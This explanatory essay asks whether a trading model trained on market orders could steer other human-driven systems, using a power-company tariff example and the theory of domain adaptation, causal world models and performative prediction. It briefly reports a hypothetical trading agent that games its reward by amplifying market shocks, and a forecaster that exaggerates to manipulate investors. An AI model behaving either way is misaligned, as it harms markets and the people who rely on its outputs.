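# Narrow AI systems used outside their original domain: could a trading model trained on human behaviour become a general-purpose controller?

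## What a trading model learns and what it means to use it elsewhere

A trading model is a computer program that takes in financial market data and produces either a forecast or an order to buy or sell. It is a narrow system, meaning its developers trained and tested it for one task or on one kind of data. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates in its October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report* that financial institutions have used machine learning and related methods for about 20 years.

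Market data record what people do with their money, so a model that predicts markets well may seem to have learned something about people in general. A much larger hypothesis is that such a model could be used outside finance to steer other things that depend on human behaviour, such as electricity use, road traffic or the flow of patients through a hospital. A general-purpose controller can choose actions that steer many different kinds of system towards a chosen outcome, whereas a thermostat can steer only one kind.

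A domain is a setting with its own inputs, possible actions and measure of success. In equity trading, the inputs are orders and prices, the actions are buying, selling and waiting, and the usual measure is profit. Hospital admissions differ in all three. Transfer means using in one domain what a model learned in another, with or without further training.

### Orders in, forecasts or orders out

Most modern exchanges keep a limit order book for each share, a live list of the buy and sell orders still waiting for a match. A trader can add an order at a stated price, trade at once against the best price on the list, or cancel an earlier order. The exchange matches the best-priced order first and, if prices tie, the oldest. The stream of orders and cancellations is called the order flow. *TradeFM* (Kawawa-Beaudan, Sood and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented record in which someone adds an order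 at 09:45:38 to sell 750 Apple shares at $182.50, two cents above the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. The record includes the time, action, side (buy or sell), price and size, but not the trader's reason.

Some trading models work from order flow, others take in only past prices, and the IMF found that firms also extract signals from text, including social media posts and regulatory filings. Whatever the input, the output is usually simple, such as the probability that the next order will be a sale, the price expected ten seconds from now, or an instruction like "buy 200 shares at $182.44".

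Developers train these models for one of two goals. The first is to predict the next event, and profit isn't part of this objective. Given the events e₁ to eₜ₋₁, the model assigns a probability to every possible next event. Training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the total of log P(eₜ | e₁, …, eₜ₋₁) over the whole dataset. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural log of the probability the model gave to the event that came next, so a probability of 0.02 gives a penalty of about 3.9 and a probability of 0.2 gives about 1.6.

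The other goal is to earn money. In this case the model is trained by reinforcement learning. It places orders in a real or simulated market and receives a reward after each one, such as the profit minus a penalty for risk. The reward depends on the results of the model's own actions, and training favours the choices that led to a higher total reward.

In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech he gave as an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, Hall (2024) likewise argues that a network that simulates the market is only a prediction engine, and that a trading agent must also take account of its own risk, profit and loss. A predictor outputs forecasts, while an agent chooses actions and its developers judge it by the results. A few lines of code can turn a predictor into an agent that buys when the forecast is above the price and sells when it is below. Hall argues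 that a rule this crude also needs limits on risk and a level of loss at which trading stops.

The models in everyday use may be much simpler than this suggests. Hall cites a survey by the Dutch regulator AFM of proprietary traders (firms that trade with their own money). It found that machine learning was widespread but mostly took the form of linear and logistic regression, which are simpler statistical methods than neural networks. The inputs included the size and balance of the order book, recent trends and volatility. His understanding in 2024 was that firms used deep learning to look for signals and then put those signals into more predictable programs. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) now refers to an extended use of AI in algorithmic trading, and researchers have begun to build foundation models for markets, which are large models trained on broad data and then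 adapted to particular tasks. *M3* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes one that was trained on stock market orders and generates future orders together with the changing state of the order book. Its uses in the paper are all still about markets: forecasting, stress tests and the study of how a large order moves the price.

### Whose behaviour the data record

Every order results from a human decision. Either a person chose to buy or sell, or a person wrote a program, gave it money and let it run. In that sense order flow is a record of human behaviour, though it can be a very indirect one.

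In India, where individuals make up the majority of traders in the ordinary share market, algorithms accounted for roughly 54% of trades by value on the National Stock Exchange by the end of February 2025, according to Business Standard's *Trading with machine*. This does not mean that machines made 54% of the decisions, because regulators define algorithmic trading broadly. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* explains, for example, that trading in the European Union is algorithmic if a computer determines any single parameter of an order, beyond routing it or processing it afterwards. A pension fund manager who decides to sell a million shares and leaves the timing to a program is therefore trading algorithmically, and a model later trained on those orders is learning from a human decision that software has split into pieces.

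Programs also generate a larger share of orders than of completed trades. WatersTechnology's *Esma Examines HFT, CSDs in Risk Report* describes an ESMA study of 100 European stocks in which high-frequency traders, whose programs send and cancel orders very quickly, accounted for around 60% of orders but only 22% of the value traded. The share of value depends on the method, and CMS's *ESMA* (2014) gives a range of 24% to 43% for a 100-stock sample from May 2013. The numbers are old, but the gap matters for any model that learns from order flow, because it trains on orders and cancellations, and most orders never become trades.

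The people who appear in the data are not a cross-section of the public. NSE's *Market Pulse July 2026* (2026), the Indian exchange's monthly review, reports that 0.3% of active investors in the cash market generated nearly 80% of turnover in June 2026. Individuals of all sizes contributed 32.7%. About 39% of the individual investors who traded that month did so on only one day, and together they produced about 0.6% of turnover. These shares only approximate what a model would train on, because turnover measures the value of trades rather than the number of orders. Still, an ordinary saver who buys a few shares and holds them adds very little to the data.

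Much of the regularity in order flow may come from rules that force or forbid trades, rather than from psychology. Hall describes traders who study these "constraints": funds that must rebalance at the end of the month, risk limits that force a sale, and mandates that forbid certain holdings. A model can exploit such patterns without learning anything that applies to people in other settings, such as a kitchen.

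*What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?* (2026) describes an experiment with artificial order flow from simulators. The simulators' components included "zero-intelligence" flow, in which orders arrive at random without any strategy, and Hawkes processes, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of more events. The researchers knew the simulators' exact rules, so they could calculate the best possible forecast and compare the model's forecast with it. They conclude that training a model to predict the next event produces a form of Bayesian inference, in which the model's forecasts shift as orders arrive, as if it were updating the odds on which process is generating them. Because the simulators contained no people, accurate prediction of order flow is not, by itself, evidence that a model has learned anything about human beings.

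### A power company buys a trading model

Suppose a firm has trained a model on several years of stock orders and offers it to a power company. The company wants to set electricity prices hour by hour so that households shift some of their use away from the early evening, when the network is under most strain. The example assumes that households respond to price at least a little.

Household electricity is a favourable case for transfer from market trading. In both domains, people respond to prices, the data are long time-stamped sequences of numbers, and the effects of a price change appear soon afterwards. Assigning hospital beds with the same model would have none of these advantages, so if market training doesn't help with household electricity, there is little reason to expect it to help with hospital beds. Success with electricity would show transfer between two domains built around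 prices, which is far short of general-purpose control.

A model that applied the market pattern unchanged to household electricity use could get the direction of the response to price wrong. A trader buys a share to sell it again and cares what other traders will do next. Hall gives the case of a trader who expects more selling and so sells an asset that is already cheap. In a market, a falling price can bring out more sellers and a rising one can attract buyers. A household buys electricity to use it, for example to cook dinner, and the power company needs a rising price to reduce demand.

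This difficulty is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. It also occurs within finance. Hall cites the hedge fund LTCM, which nearly collapsed in 1998 after the Asian and Russian crises; its risk calculations had left out data from earlier turbulent periods such as 1987. The shift was milder in the experiment with artificial order flow. When the researchers ran their models on real order flow with no further training (a zero-shot test), performance depended on how well the simulations had covered the statistical properties of real order flow. Moving from share orders to electricity meters is a much larger shift because the meaning of the inputs changes along with their statistics.

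### Four ways to repurpose a model

Repurposing a system means using it for something other than what its developers built and tested it for. The word covers four different acts, and a headline about a "trading AI" running a power network could refer to any of them.

| What the new user does | What remains of the market training | At the power company |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the same weights unchanged | All of it | Engineers convert meter readings into the format of stock orders and feed them in |
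| Fine-tunes the weights, that is, trains them further on a smaller and more specific dataset | Some of it, depending on how much the new training overwrites | The model trains further on a few months of tariffs and meter readings |
| Retrains the method on new data | The design and the training procedure, but none of the weights | The company trains a blank copy of the model on household data alone |
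| Makes the model one component of a larger agent | All of it, alongside skills from elsewhere | A language model plans the tariffs and consults the trading model for forecasts |

Only some of these bear on the hypothesis. If the company retrains the method from scratch and it works, the design is versatile, but the new model has learned nothing from traders' behaviour. Fine-tuning is harder to interpret because of what Hall calls the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites relationships that a network learned earlier. A fine-tuned model may therefore owe its success entirely to the new data. Comparing it with a blank model trained on the same household data would show how much the market training contributed. For a larger agent, the equivalent test is to remove the trading model and see whether the tariffs get worse.

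### What the hypothesis requires

The idea that a trading model could become a general-purpose controller is based on conjecture rather than a recorded case. Hall reports none and calls his analysis an extended thought experiment. He presents even a neural network that selects and executes trades within a market as a future possibility. In 2024, the IMF likewise described radically new investment strategies built on generative AI as mostly speculative. The hypothesis has four steps, all of which must hold.

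To be useful to the power company, the model must have learned something about people that holds outside markets. A pattern such as "funds sell at the end of the month" wouldn't help, but "people ignore small price changes and react to large ones" might, if the model had learned it and it were true of households as well as traders.

The model must also be able to take the new domain's inputs and produce outputs that can be used there. An order-flow model takes a price, a size, a side and a cancellation as inputs. A household meter reports kilowatt-hours, and electricity already used can't be cancelled. The output also has to change from an order to a tariff. Someone must build the translation for both inputs and outputs, and a clever translation may contain most of the skill that observers then credit to the model.

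The model must also represent what its own actions cause. Market data are a poor source for this because, as Zhang and colleagues observe, they record only what happened. They show what followed a large sale but not what would have followed had the seller waited. The power company's records have the same gap. If prices were high on cold evenings because demand was high, a model could learn that high prices go with heavy use. That pattern would help it forecast demand but badly mislead it in setting tariffs. The company's actions also have a larger effect than those of a trader with small orders, who barely moves the market, because the company sets the price that every customer pays.

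Finally, the model needs a goal in the new domain. A model trained only to predict the next event has no goal for electricity until somebody adds one, such as flattening the evening peak. A model trained to make a profit has learned habits that may not suit the company. Hall warns that a model will pursue whatever measure its reward specifies, even if that measure was only a stand-in for what people wanted. His extreme case is a trading agent that learns to amplify shocks because unstable markets are the most profitable. It is an open question whether similar behaviour would carry over to electricity, and testing how well the model forecasts demand would not answer it.

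A failure of oversight is a separate condition for harm, not one of the steps, and it can matter whether or not the hypothesis is true. A capable controller may do little damage if its operators can see what it is doing, cap its actions and switch it off. Hall wants internal stop limits, human oversight and a kill switch for any deep trading algorithm, and most of the market participants who responded to the IMF regarded a human in the loop as essential. Without these safeguards, even an incapable model can do a lot of damage. A tariff program that had learned nothing about households could double the price of heating on the coldest night of the year if nobody at the company checked its output.

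## Theory of when a model trained in one domain works in another

A power company that might run a trading model on household meters would want to know in advance how many mistakes to expect, and learning theorists have a partial answer. They call the training data's domain the source and the new domain the target, and they have proved limits on the target error that depend on how much the two domains have in common. More recent theorems show what an agent must have learned if it can cope with many changes or reach many goals.

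### A ceiling on the error in the new domain

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) counts among the cornerstones of the field a limit that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). It applies to questions with two possible answers. In the form given by *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021), it holds for any model h in a chosen class, such as all neural networks of one design:

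target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ × divergence + joint error

The source error is the share of questions that h gets wrong in its training domain.

The divergence measures how much the inputs of the two domains differ for models of this class. Any two models in the class disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those fractions that any pair can produce. Because it depends only on inputs, the company could estimate it from meter readings without knowing any of the right answers.

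The joint error does depend on the right answers. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) defines it as the smallest sum of source error and target error that any one model in the class can reach.

To prove the bound, let g be the model that reaches the joint error. Wherever h is wrong about a household, either g is wrong too or the two disagree, so h's target error is at most g's target error plus the rate at which h and g disagree about households. That rate can exceed their rate of disagreement in the market by at most half the divergence. In the market, h and g disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. h's target error is therefore at most its source error plus half the divergence plus the joint error, which is the sum of g's source and target errors.

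Suppose the company wants a yes/no forecast of whether a household's electricity use will fall in the hour after a price rise. The trading model already predicts something similar, whether buying will fall after a share price rises, and engineers have put both kinds of data into the same format. With invented figures of 0.10 for the source error, 0.30 for half the divergence and 0.05 for the joint error, the ceiling on the model's error in the new task is 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.45. This guarantees at most 45 wrong answers in 100, which is only slightly better than the 50 or so expected from tossing a coin.

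The joint error grows when the same input has different correct answers in the two domains. Traders and households can respond to a price rise in opposite ways, and no single model can give both answers to one input. If this raises the joint error to 0.40, the ceiling becomes 0.80, which is higher than the error rate of a coin flip.

The 0.80 is only an upper limit, so although the company has lost its guarantee, the model's true error on households could be much lower. The joint error is the smallest sum of market and household errors that any model can reach, so h's two errors must add up to at least 0.40. Its market error is 0.10, which puts its household error between 0.30 and 0.80. At the lower end of that range, the model would still do better than the coin.

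A large divergence on its own has a weaker effect. If half the divergence were 0.60 and the joint error were still 0.05, the ceiling would be 0.75, but the model could still get every household right. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) concludes only that there are no guarantees when the joint error is large, while Ben-David, as quoted in the 2020 survey, concludes that no classifier does well in both domains. His stronger conclusion follows from a large joint error but would not follow from a large divergence alone.

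The joint error is also the hardest of the three quantities to measure. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) points out that it is usually intractable to compute for practical classes of model, and calls the bound "very conservative and loose in many cases". The paper replaces the joint error with a measure of how far apart the right answers are in the two domains. A model will then succeed if its source error is small and the two domains have similar inputs and similar right answers, although it may also succeed without these conditions. To estimate either quantity, the company needs records of how households responded to past prices. If it has many, it could train a model on them instead of on market data.

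The translation between the two domains affects all of these numbers. Engineers could rescale meter readings until they look like order sizes, which would reduce the divergence. But the rescaling might also remove the difference between a home with electric heating and one without, and then the joint error would rise. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* describes the same side effect in methods that train a network to make source and target inputs look alike. In the extreme case, the inputs match perfectly, so the divergence is zero, but every right answer is reversed. A model that is wrong 10% of the time in the market is then wrong 90% of the time about households. Reversing its answers would bring the error back to 10%, but engineers would have to check the answers against real households to know that.

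### When earlier training does harm

Negative transfer happens when source training leaves a model worse at the target task than it would have been without that training. The bound doesn't compare these two cases, so a target error of 0.25 might be much better than the company could achieve with its own data, or worse.

Comparing the fine-tuned model with a blank copy, as described earlier, measures negative transfer directly. Suppose that after two months of meter data the blank copy has an error of 0.20 and the fine-tuned trading model has an error of 0.26. The market training has then raised the error by 0.06, perhaps because two months of data were too few to undo the learned association between higher prices and more buying. With two years of data, both models might reach 0.12, and the market training would make no difference. Whether transfer is negative therefore depends on how much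 target data the new user has, as well as on the two domains.

### Agents that cope with many changes

Forecasting errors are only part of the hypothesis, because a controller also has to choose actions. In 1970 Conant and Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", but the theorem proves less than the title suggests. As Richens and Everitt explain in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), it shows only that some optimal regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, which could be as trivial as doing the same thing in every state.

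Richens and Everitt prove a more definite result about an agent that sees some of the variables in its environment, makes one decision and receives a payoff. The agent's regret is the gap between its average payoff and the best average payoff that any decision rule could achieve. A shift is a change that someone makes to the environment from outside, such as fixing the temperature at freezing or adding two degrees to it. Shifts can be mixed, so that one change happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent learns which shift has taken place but gets no practice under it.

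If the agent decides optimally under every mixture of these shifts, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the true causal model of everything that affects the payoff. A causal model lists which variables directly influence which others and the probability of each variable's value given its direct causes. An imperfect agent's decisions give an approximate model, which may miss some weak causal links. If the agent's regret is never more than δ, each probability in the reconstructed model is off by at most γ(δ), where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows linearly in δ when δ is small compared with the best achievable payoff.

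A small example shows how decisions reveal an agent's model. The company must decide a day ahead whether to buy extra power. Buying gains one unit of money if demand is high and loses one if it is low, while not buying gains and loses nothing. On cold evenings, demand is high with probability 0.8. An outside observer doesn't know this probability but can watch what the agent does under different shifts.

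1. If someone makes the evening cold, buying gains 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, so a good agent buys.
2. If someone forces demand to be low, buying loses 1, so a good agent doesn't buy.
3. If the evening is cold with probability q and demand is forced low otherwise, buying gains 0.6q − (1 − q) on average. This is zero when q = 0.625.
4. The observer raises q from zero and sees the agent start to buy at 0.625. Since the switch comes where the probability of high demand equals 1/(2q), the observer recovers the 0.8.

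An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 could switch anywhere between about 0.59 and 0.66, so the observer's estimate would fall between 0.76 and 0.84. Repeating the exercise with mild evenings would show whether temperature affects demand. The full proof works back from the payoff in the same way, one variable at a time.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. The observer must know how the payoff depends on the variables. The best decision must change when the environment changes, since otherwise a single fixed rule would do. The agent must have low regret under all mixtures of shifts, although Richens and Everitt expect that a smaller set would still reveal part of the causal model. The result holds for almost all decision tasks, and the exceptions require very finely tuned probabilities.

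The most restrictive assumption here is that the decision must not alter the variables that determine the payoff. Buying power a day ahead satisfies this assumption because the purchase doesn't change how much electricity households use. Setting tariffs violates it, since tariffs are meant to change household use. Richens and Everitt expect their proof to extend to such cases, but the published theorem doesn't cover them.

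Their result also limits what a model can learn from training data. Suppose we have plentiful records of two variables that move together, but the records don't show which one causes the other. An agent that had low regret under every shift of both variables would have to encode the direction of cause, so no method can produce such an agent from those records alone without further assumptions. Even unlimited order flow data may not show which variables cause which.

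### Agents that can reach many goals

Setting tariffs over a whole winter is a long chain of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that act in this way. The environment has a finite number of states, and after each action it moves to a new state with a fixed probability, written P. The paper defines a world model as a set of estimates of all these probabilities with a known limit on the error.

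The goals are instructions such as "reach this state next" or "reach it eventually". They can form sequences, and a goal can offer a choice between sequences. The depth n is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance possible. Richens and colleagues prove that the behaviour of any such agent, for n greater than 1, determines an estimate P̂ of each probability with

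|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

When δ is small and n is large, the error scales as O(δ/√n) + O(1/n), where O(·) leaves out constant factors.

The extraction method works like a bet. Suppose that raising the price during the evening peak lowers household use with probability 0.7. The agent is given a goal that involves trying this 100 times, and its first action must commit it to one of two outcomes: use falls at most k times, or use falls more than k times. When k is small, a good agent picks "more than k". As k increases, the agent switches to "at most k" at around 70, the middle of the likely range of successes. The observer divides this switching point by the number of attempts and gets roughly 0.7, without looking inside the agent.

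A goal made of a hundred attempts has depth 201. If the agent's failure rate is at most 0.2, the formula limits the error in the estimate to about 0.05. With ten attempts, the depth is 21 and the limit is about 0.16. Agents that manage longer tasks must contain better models, even if they fail fairly often.

Rare events are an exception. For an outcome with a probability of 0.01, the limit on the error at depth 201 is about 0.011, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent could therefore meet the standard and still treat the event as impossible, and for a power company that event might be a network failure.

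By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal agent that looks only one step ahead, which they call myopic, need not contain a world model. It only has to pick the action most likely to succeed immediately. If raising and lowering the price were equally likely to reduce use, either choice would be optimal whether that likelihood was 1% or 99%, so the agent's choice couldn't be used to infer the likelihood. A myopic agent may still contain a world model, but perfect one-step performance is no evidence of one.

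Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than reaching new goals in the same environment. An agent could pursue any goal in an unchanged market without information about which of two simultaneous variables drives the other, but it would need that information if somebody altered one of them from outside.

### Where this leaves a trading model

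The main result in both papers is that general ability implies a world model, so finding an accurate model of the market inside a trading system would not show that the system is general. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions for any payoff and any shift, with regret that grows linearly with the model's error when that error is small. But the payoff and the shifts must involve variables already in the model, and even a perfect causal model of an order book has no variable for electric heating.

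Most trading models don't meet the theorems' conditions. A model that predicts the next order doesn't pursue goals, and it can contain probabilities of what comes next in the market without having any general ability. A trading agent trained for profit has only one goal. If its developers reward it for the result of each trade separately, it is close to the myopic case, and a good trading record would then be little evidence of whether it represents the longer-term effects of its actions.

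The move to electricity also falls outside the shifts that Richens and Everitt analyse, since they exclude changes to the set of variables. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) treat such changes as a separate problem in *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations*. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player crosses obstacles to reach a coin. If only the background or the number of obstacles changes, the game still contains the same kinds of object, and an agent can often carry on. Harder levels introduce enemies that never appeared before, and the agent needs retraining.

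The method of Yang and colleagues first adjusts a few numbers in its existing model to fit data from the new task. If the predictions are still poor, it adds new variables, estimates the model again and removes the variables that the task doesn't need. A calm market that turns volatile resembles the first case, in which the existing variables are enough. Household electricity resembles the second, because almost every variable is new, including temperature, insulation, working hours and the tariff itself. Price and time of day might carry over from the trading model, but even price has a different effect. The method can add the missing variables, but it learns them from data in the new domain, so the resulting skill would come partly or mostly from household data.

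The theorem about many goals is more useful to the company when read in reverse. An agent without a good model of how households respond can't be reliable across long tasks. If a price rise lowers use with probability 0.7, but the trading model, run unchanged, follows the market pattern and acts as though the probability were 0.3, its error is 0.4. At depth 201, the formula then gives a failure rate of at least 0.98. The model's chance of success on at least one goal of that depth would therefore be less than 2% of the best controller's. This calculation assumes that the households meet the theorem's conditions, but it doesn't depend on the model's size or design, or on how much order flow it has processed.

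A much less ambitious tariff program could avoid the problem. If the company only wants lower use in the next hour, the program only has to choose whether to raise or lower the price, and a simple rule can do that. Such a program might work well for years, but its success would not be a sign of general-purpose control, since neither theorem requires a world model for a single one-step goal.

### Proofs and real systems

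Proofs of this kind cover every system that meets their conditions, including systems nobody has built, which no experiment on a particular trading model can do. If a vendor claimed that its model could steer households towards any goal without containing information about how households respond, the company could reject the claim without a trial, provided the conditions held.

The conditions are hard to check. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the full state of its environment, that the probabilities never change and that every state can be reached from every other. A power company can't see who is at home, and its customers buy electric cars and change their habits. No one can test an agent under every possible mixture of shifts, so even a hundred successes can't prove that it is completely robust, although a single clear failure can disprove it.

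The theorems also don't cover how an agent acquires or uses its world model. Richens and Everitt note that rewarding an agent isn't enough if the causes can't be identified from its training data. Richens and colleagues prove that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, but don't claim that the agent uses it to plan.

Breaking a condition removes the guarantee, but the conclusion may still hold approximately. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their extraction method in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of random experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps. Every group of agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked reasonably well. With the setting that controls maximum goal depth at 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities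 fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. Longer goals hardly helped with the least experienced agents, whose error was still 0.155 at a setting of 600, presumably because there was little more knowledge to extract.

Those agents had explicit world models by design, although the extraction method had no access to them. The experiment therefore tests whether an observer can recover a model from behaviour, and it adds no evidence that agents without a built-in model acquire one. Its world also had only 20 states, vastly fewer than the order book of even one share can have.

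## Why predicting people is different from controlling them

A model forecasts human behaviour by learning what usually follows from people's actions. To control people, it would have to predict the effects of its own actions, which records of human behaviour may not show. People also adjust when someone tries to steer them, so a prediction that was correct at first can become wrong.

### Seeing a sale and forcing a sale

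Suppose a company has bad news on half of all days and good news on the other half. A trader who reads the news sells shares with probability 0.8 after bad news and 0.2 after good news. The share price falls with probability 0.9 after bad news and 0.2 after good news. The trader's sales are too small to affect the price.

A model that sees trades and prices but not the news would learn that sales predict price falls. In 100 typical days, the trader sells on 40 of the 50 days with bad news and on 10 of the 50 days with good news. The price falls on 36 of those 40 days and on 2 of those 10, so it falls on 38 of the 50 days with a sale, a probability of 0.76. On the 50 days without a sale, the price falls 17 times, a probability of 0.34.

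Now suppose someone forces the trader to sell every day, whatever the news. The price falls on 45 of the days with bad news and 10 of the days with good news, so the probability of a fall after a forced sale is only 0.55. The probability of a fall would also be 0.55 if someone banned the trader from selling. In the notation of causal inference, P(fall | sale) = 0.76 but P(fall | do(sale)) = 0.55, where "do" marks an action imposed from outside.

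A firm that only wants to forecast the price should use 0.76, even though the sale didn't cause the fall. But a regulator who tried to support the price by banning selling would fail.

More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.76 more precise. If the data included the news, the model could calculate the 0.55 by weighting the probability of a fall under each kind of news by how often that news occurs: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2. A trial in which a coin toss decided whether the trader sold would also let the model estimate the 0.55, even with no record of the news.

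The gap causes a further problem when engineers turn a predictor into an agent by letting it carry out the actions it predicts. Suppose a next-event model generates a sale, adds it to its history and forecasts what comes next. If it treats the sale as an informed trader's, its probability of bad news rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and its probability of a price fall from 0.55 to 0.76. If it sells again and treats this as a second trader's response to the same news, the probabilities reach 0.94 and 0.86, even though the only new events are its own orders.

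*Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls this error a delusion. An agent can avoid it by treating its own actions as interventions, which are not evidence about the news, but doing so requires a causal model. Richens and Everitt's theorem also implies that a robust agent needs one. The delusion arises only when a hidden factor influences both actions and outcomes, and *Shaking the foundations* notes that many domains may not be significantly affected. Trading seems unlikely to be one of them, because order flow doesn't include traders' reasons.

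### When people respond to the policy

A randomised trial can separate the effect of an action from the circumstances in which people usually take it. A controller that relies on the trial can still misjudge the effect of a lasting policy, because people's responses depend on what they expect the policy to be. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who made it about government policy in 1976.

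The economic models that Lucas criticised in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* predicted the next state of the economy from its current state, the government's policy, random shocks and a set of fixed numbers estimated from past data. To evaluate a new policy, economists put it into the model and kept the fixed numbers the same. Lucas objected that these numbers summarise the decisions of households and firms, which depend on the policies they expect, so the numbers change when the policy does.

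Lucas didn't dispute that the models forecast well. Forecasters kept them accurate by re-estimating them often and correcting for recent errors, which works if people's behaviour drifts slowly. But he argued that the features behind this success were "unrelated to quantitative policy evaluation". Similarly, retraining a trading model every week could keep its forecasts accurate without making it any better at predicting the effects of a policy.

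One of Lucas's examples was a tax credit for firms that buy new equipment. Standard estimates assumed that firms would treat any credit as permanent, but a firm that expects the credit to disappear next year has an extra reason to buy now. Lucas considered a credit that is absent for five years on average and then available for one, with a cost of capital of 14% a year and depreciation of 15%. He calculated that when this credit became available, the amount of equipment firms wanted would rise about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied. For credits that come often but never last, the ratio was about 7. He expected somewhat smaller ratios if firms needed more than a year to adjust.

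A power company would have the same problem with tariffs. If electricity is cheap only tomorrow, a household can put off its laundry until then, but it has no reason to wait if the price has fallen permanently. A model trained on one-day discounts would overestimate how much a permanent price cut changes the timing of laundry. It could also underestimate other effects, since a household may buy a battery if evening prices are high every day, but not for a single expensive evening.

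Sometimes a pattern disappears because someone tries to use it. For example, past data can show that output rises with inflation. In Lucas's model, suppliers produce more only when prices rise faster than they expected. If they expect inflation of 2% and get 4%, output goes up. If the government then holds inflation at 4%, suppliers come to expect it and the extra output disappears, although a model fitted to the earlier data would predict a permanent gain.

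Despite his critique, Lucas thought that economists could make good quantitative assessments of tax rules that are stable and well understood, because they could then work out what people would expect. These assessments require a theory of why people respond as they do, which a model may lack even if it predicts their responses accurately.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A model can also influence people without anyone setting a policy, if people act on its forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such forecasts performative. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In another, stock price predictions affect trading and therefore prices.

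In their framework, θ stands for the numbers that define a model, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people use that model. A model is performatively stable if no other model in its class has a lower average error on the data that it generates itself:

θ_stable = the θ that minimises the average error on data from D(θ_stable)

A stable model does not change when it is retrained on new data. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data it would generate. A coin-toss example by Perdomo and colleagues shows that the two can differ. The version below applies the example to a share, with invented numbers.

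Without any forecasts, the share rises with probability 0.70 after a good signal. When investors can see a forecast, they buy more if it is high, which raises the probability by one-fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.50. A first model, trained on old data, forecasts 0.70. Investors respond, and the true probability becomes 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.74. The developers retrain the model to forecast 0.74, which moves the true probability to 0.748. Further rounds converge on 0.75. After a bad signal, the reverse happens.

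| Model | Forecast after a good signal | True probability of a rise | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before investors saw forecasts | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.194 |
| Performatively stable | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| Performatively optimal | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.183 |

The stable model forecasts a rise with probability 0.75 and the share rises 75% of the time, so a reviewer who compared forecasts with outcomes would find nothing wrong. That comparison can't show that the share would rise only 70% of the time without the model. A test on fixed historical data has a similar limitation, since recorded prices don't change in response to a trading agent's orders.

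The optimal model achieves a lower error by exaggerating. Its forecast of 0.83 is too high, but it moves the true probability further from 0.50, which makes the outcome easier to predict. Accuracy is the only objective, yet the best way to achieve it is to influence investors. Ordinary retraining doesn't find this model because each round treats the latest data as fixed.

Retraining doesn't always converge on a stable model either. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex (it curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount) and if small changes to the model cause sufficiently small changes in the data. If any one of these conditions isn't met, retraining may not converge. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, reports that retraining has also converged with neural networks, and describes a variant that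 prevents large jumps between rounds.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any online algorithm converges if it has sublinear regret, meaning that its average extra loss compared with the best single model in hindsight shrinks towards zero. But a stable model isn't necessarily a good one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable models converge on the model with the highest error on the data that results from its own use.

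### How far a predictor can steer people

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure how strongly a firm can influence a population through its algorithm. For each action the firm could take, such as deploying a new model, they calculate how much each person's data would change and take the average. Performative power is the largest average that any available action can produce:

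P = sup over actions f of (1/N) × Σ E[distance between z(u) and z_f(u)]

Here N is the number of people, z(u) is person u's current data, z_f(u) is that person's data if the firm takes action f, E is the average over chance, and "sup" means the largest value (or the limit that the values approach). Suppose the power company can choose between two new tariffs. One would change evening use by an average of 0.2 kilowatt-hours per household, and the other by 0.5. The company's performative power over evening use is then 0.5. A trial of the milder tariff alone would show that it is at least 0.2.

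The measure captures the size of a change but not its direction. If half of all households used 0.5 kilowatt-hours more and the other half used 0.5 less, performative power would still be 0.5, even though total demand hadn't changed. A firm can therefore have a lot of performative power but little control. Hardt and colleagues stress that an investigator can estimate performative power without knowing what the firm wants or whether it succeeds. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) adds that the measure can be used to assess in advance whether a platform could cause a particular change, and to quantify the effect of something it has already done.

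A firm's performative power, P, also limits how much it can gain from steering. Hardt and colleagues prove that a model trained in the ordinary way on past data has an error at most 4LP higher than that of the performatively optimal model, where L is how quickly the error can change as the data change. If P is close to zero, the firm can do little better than learn from the data it has.

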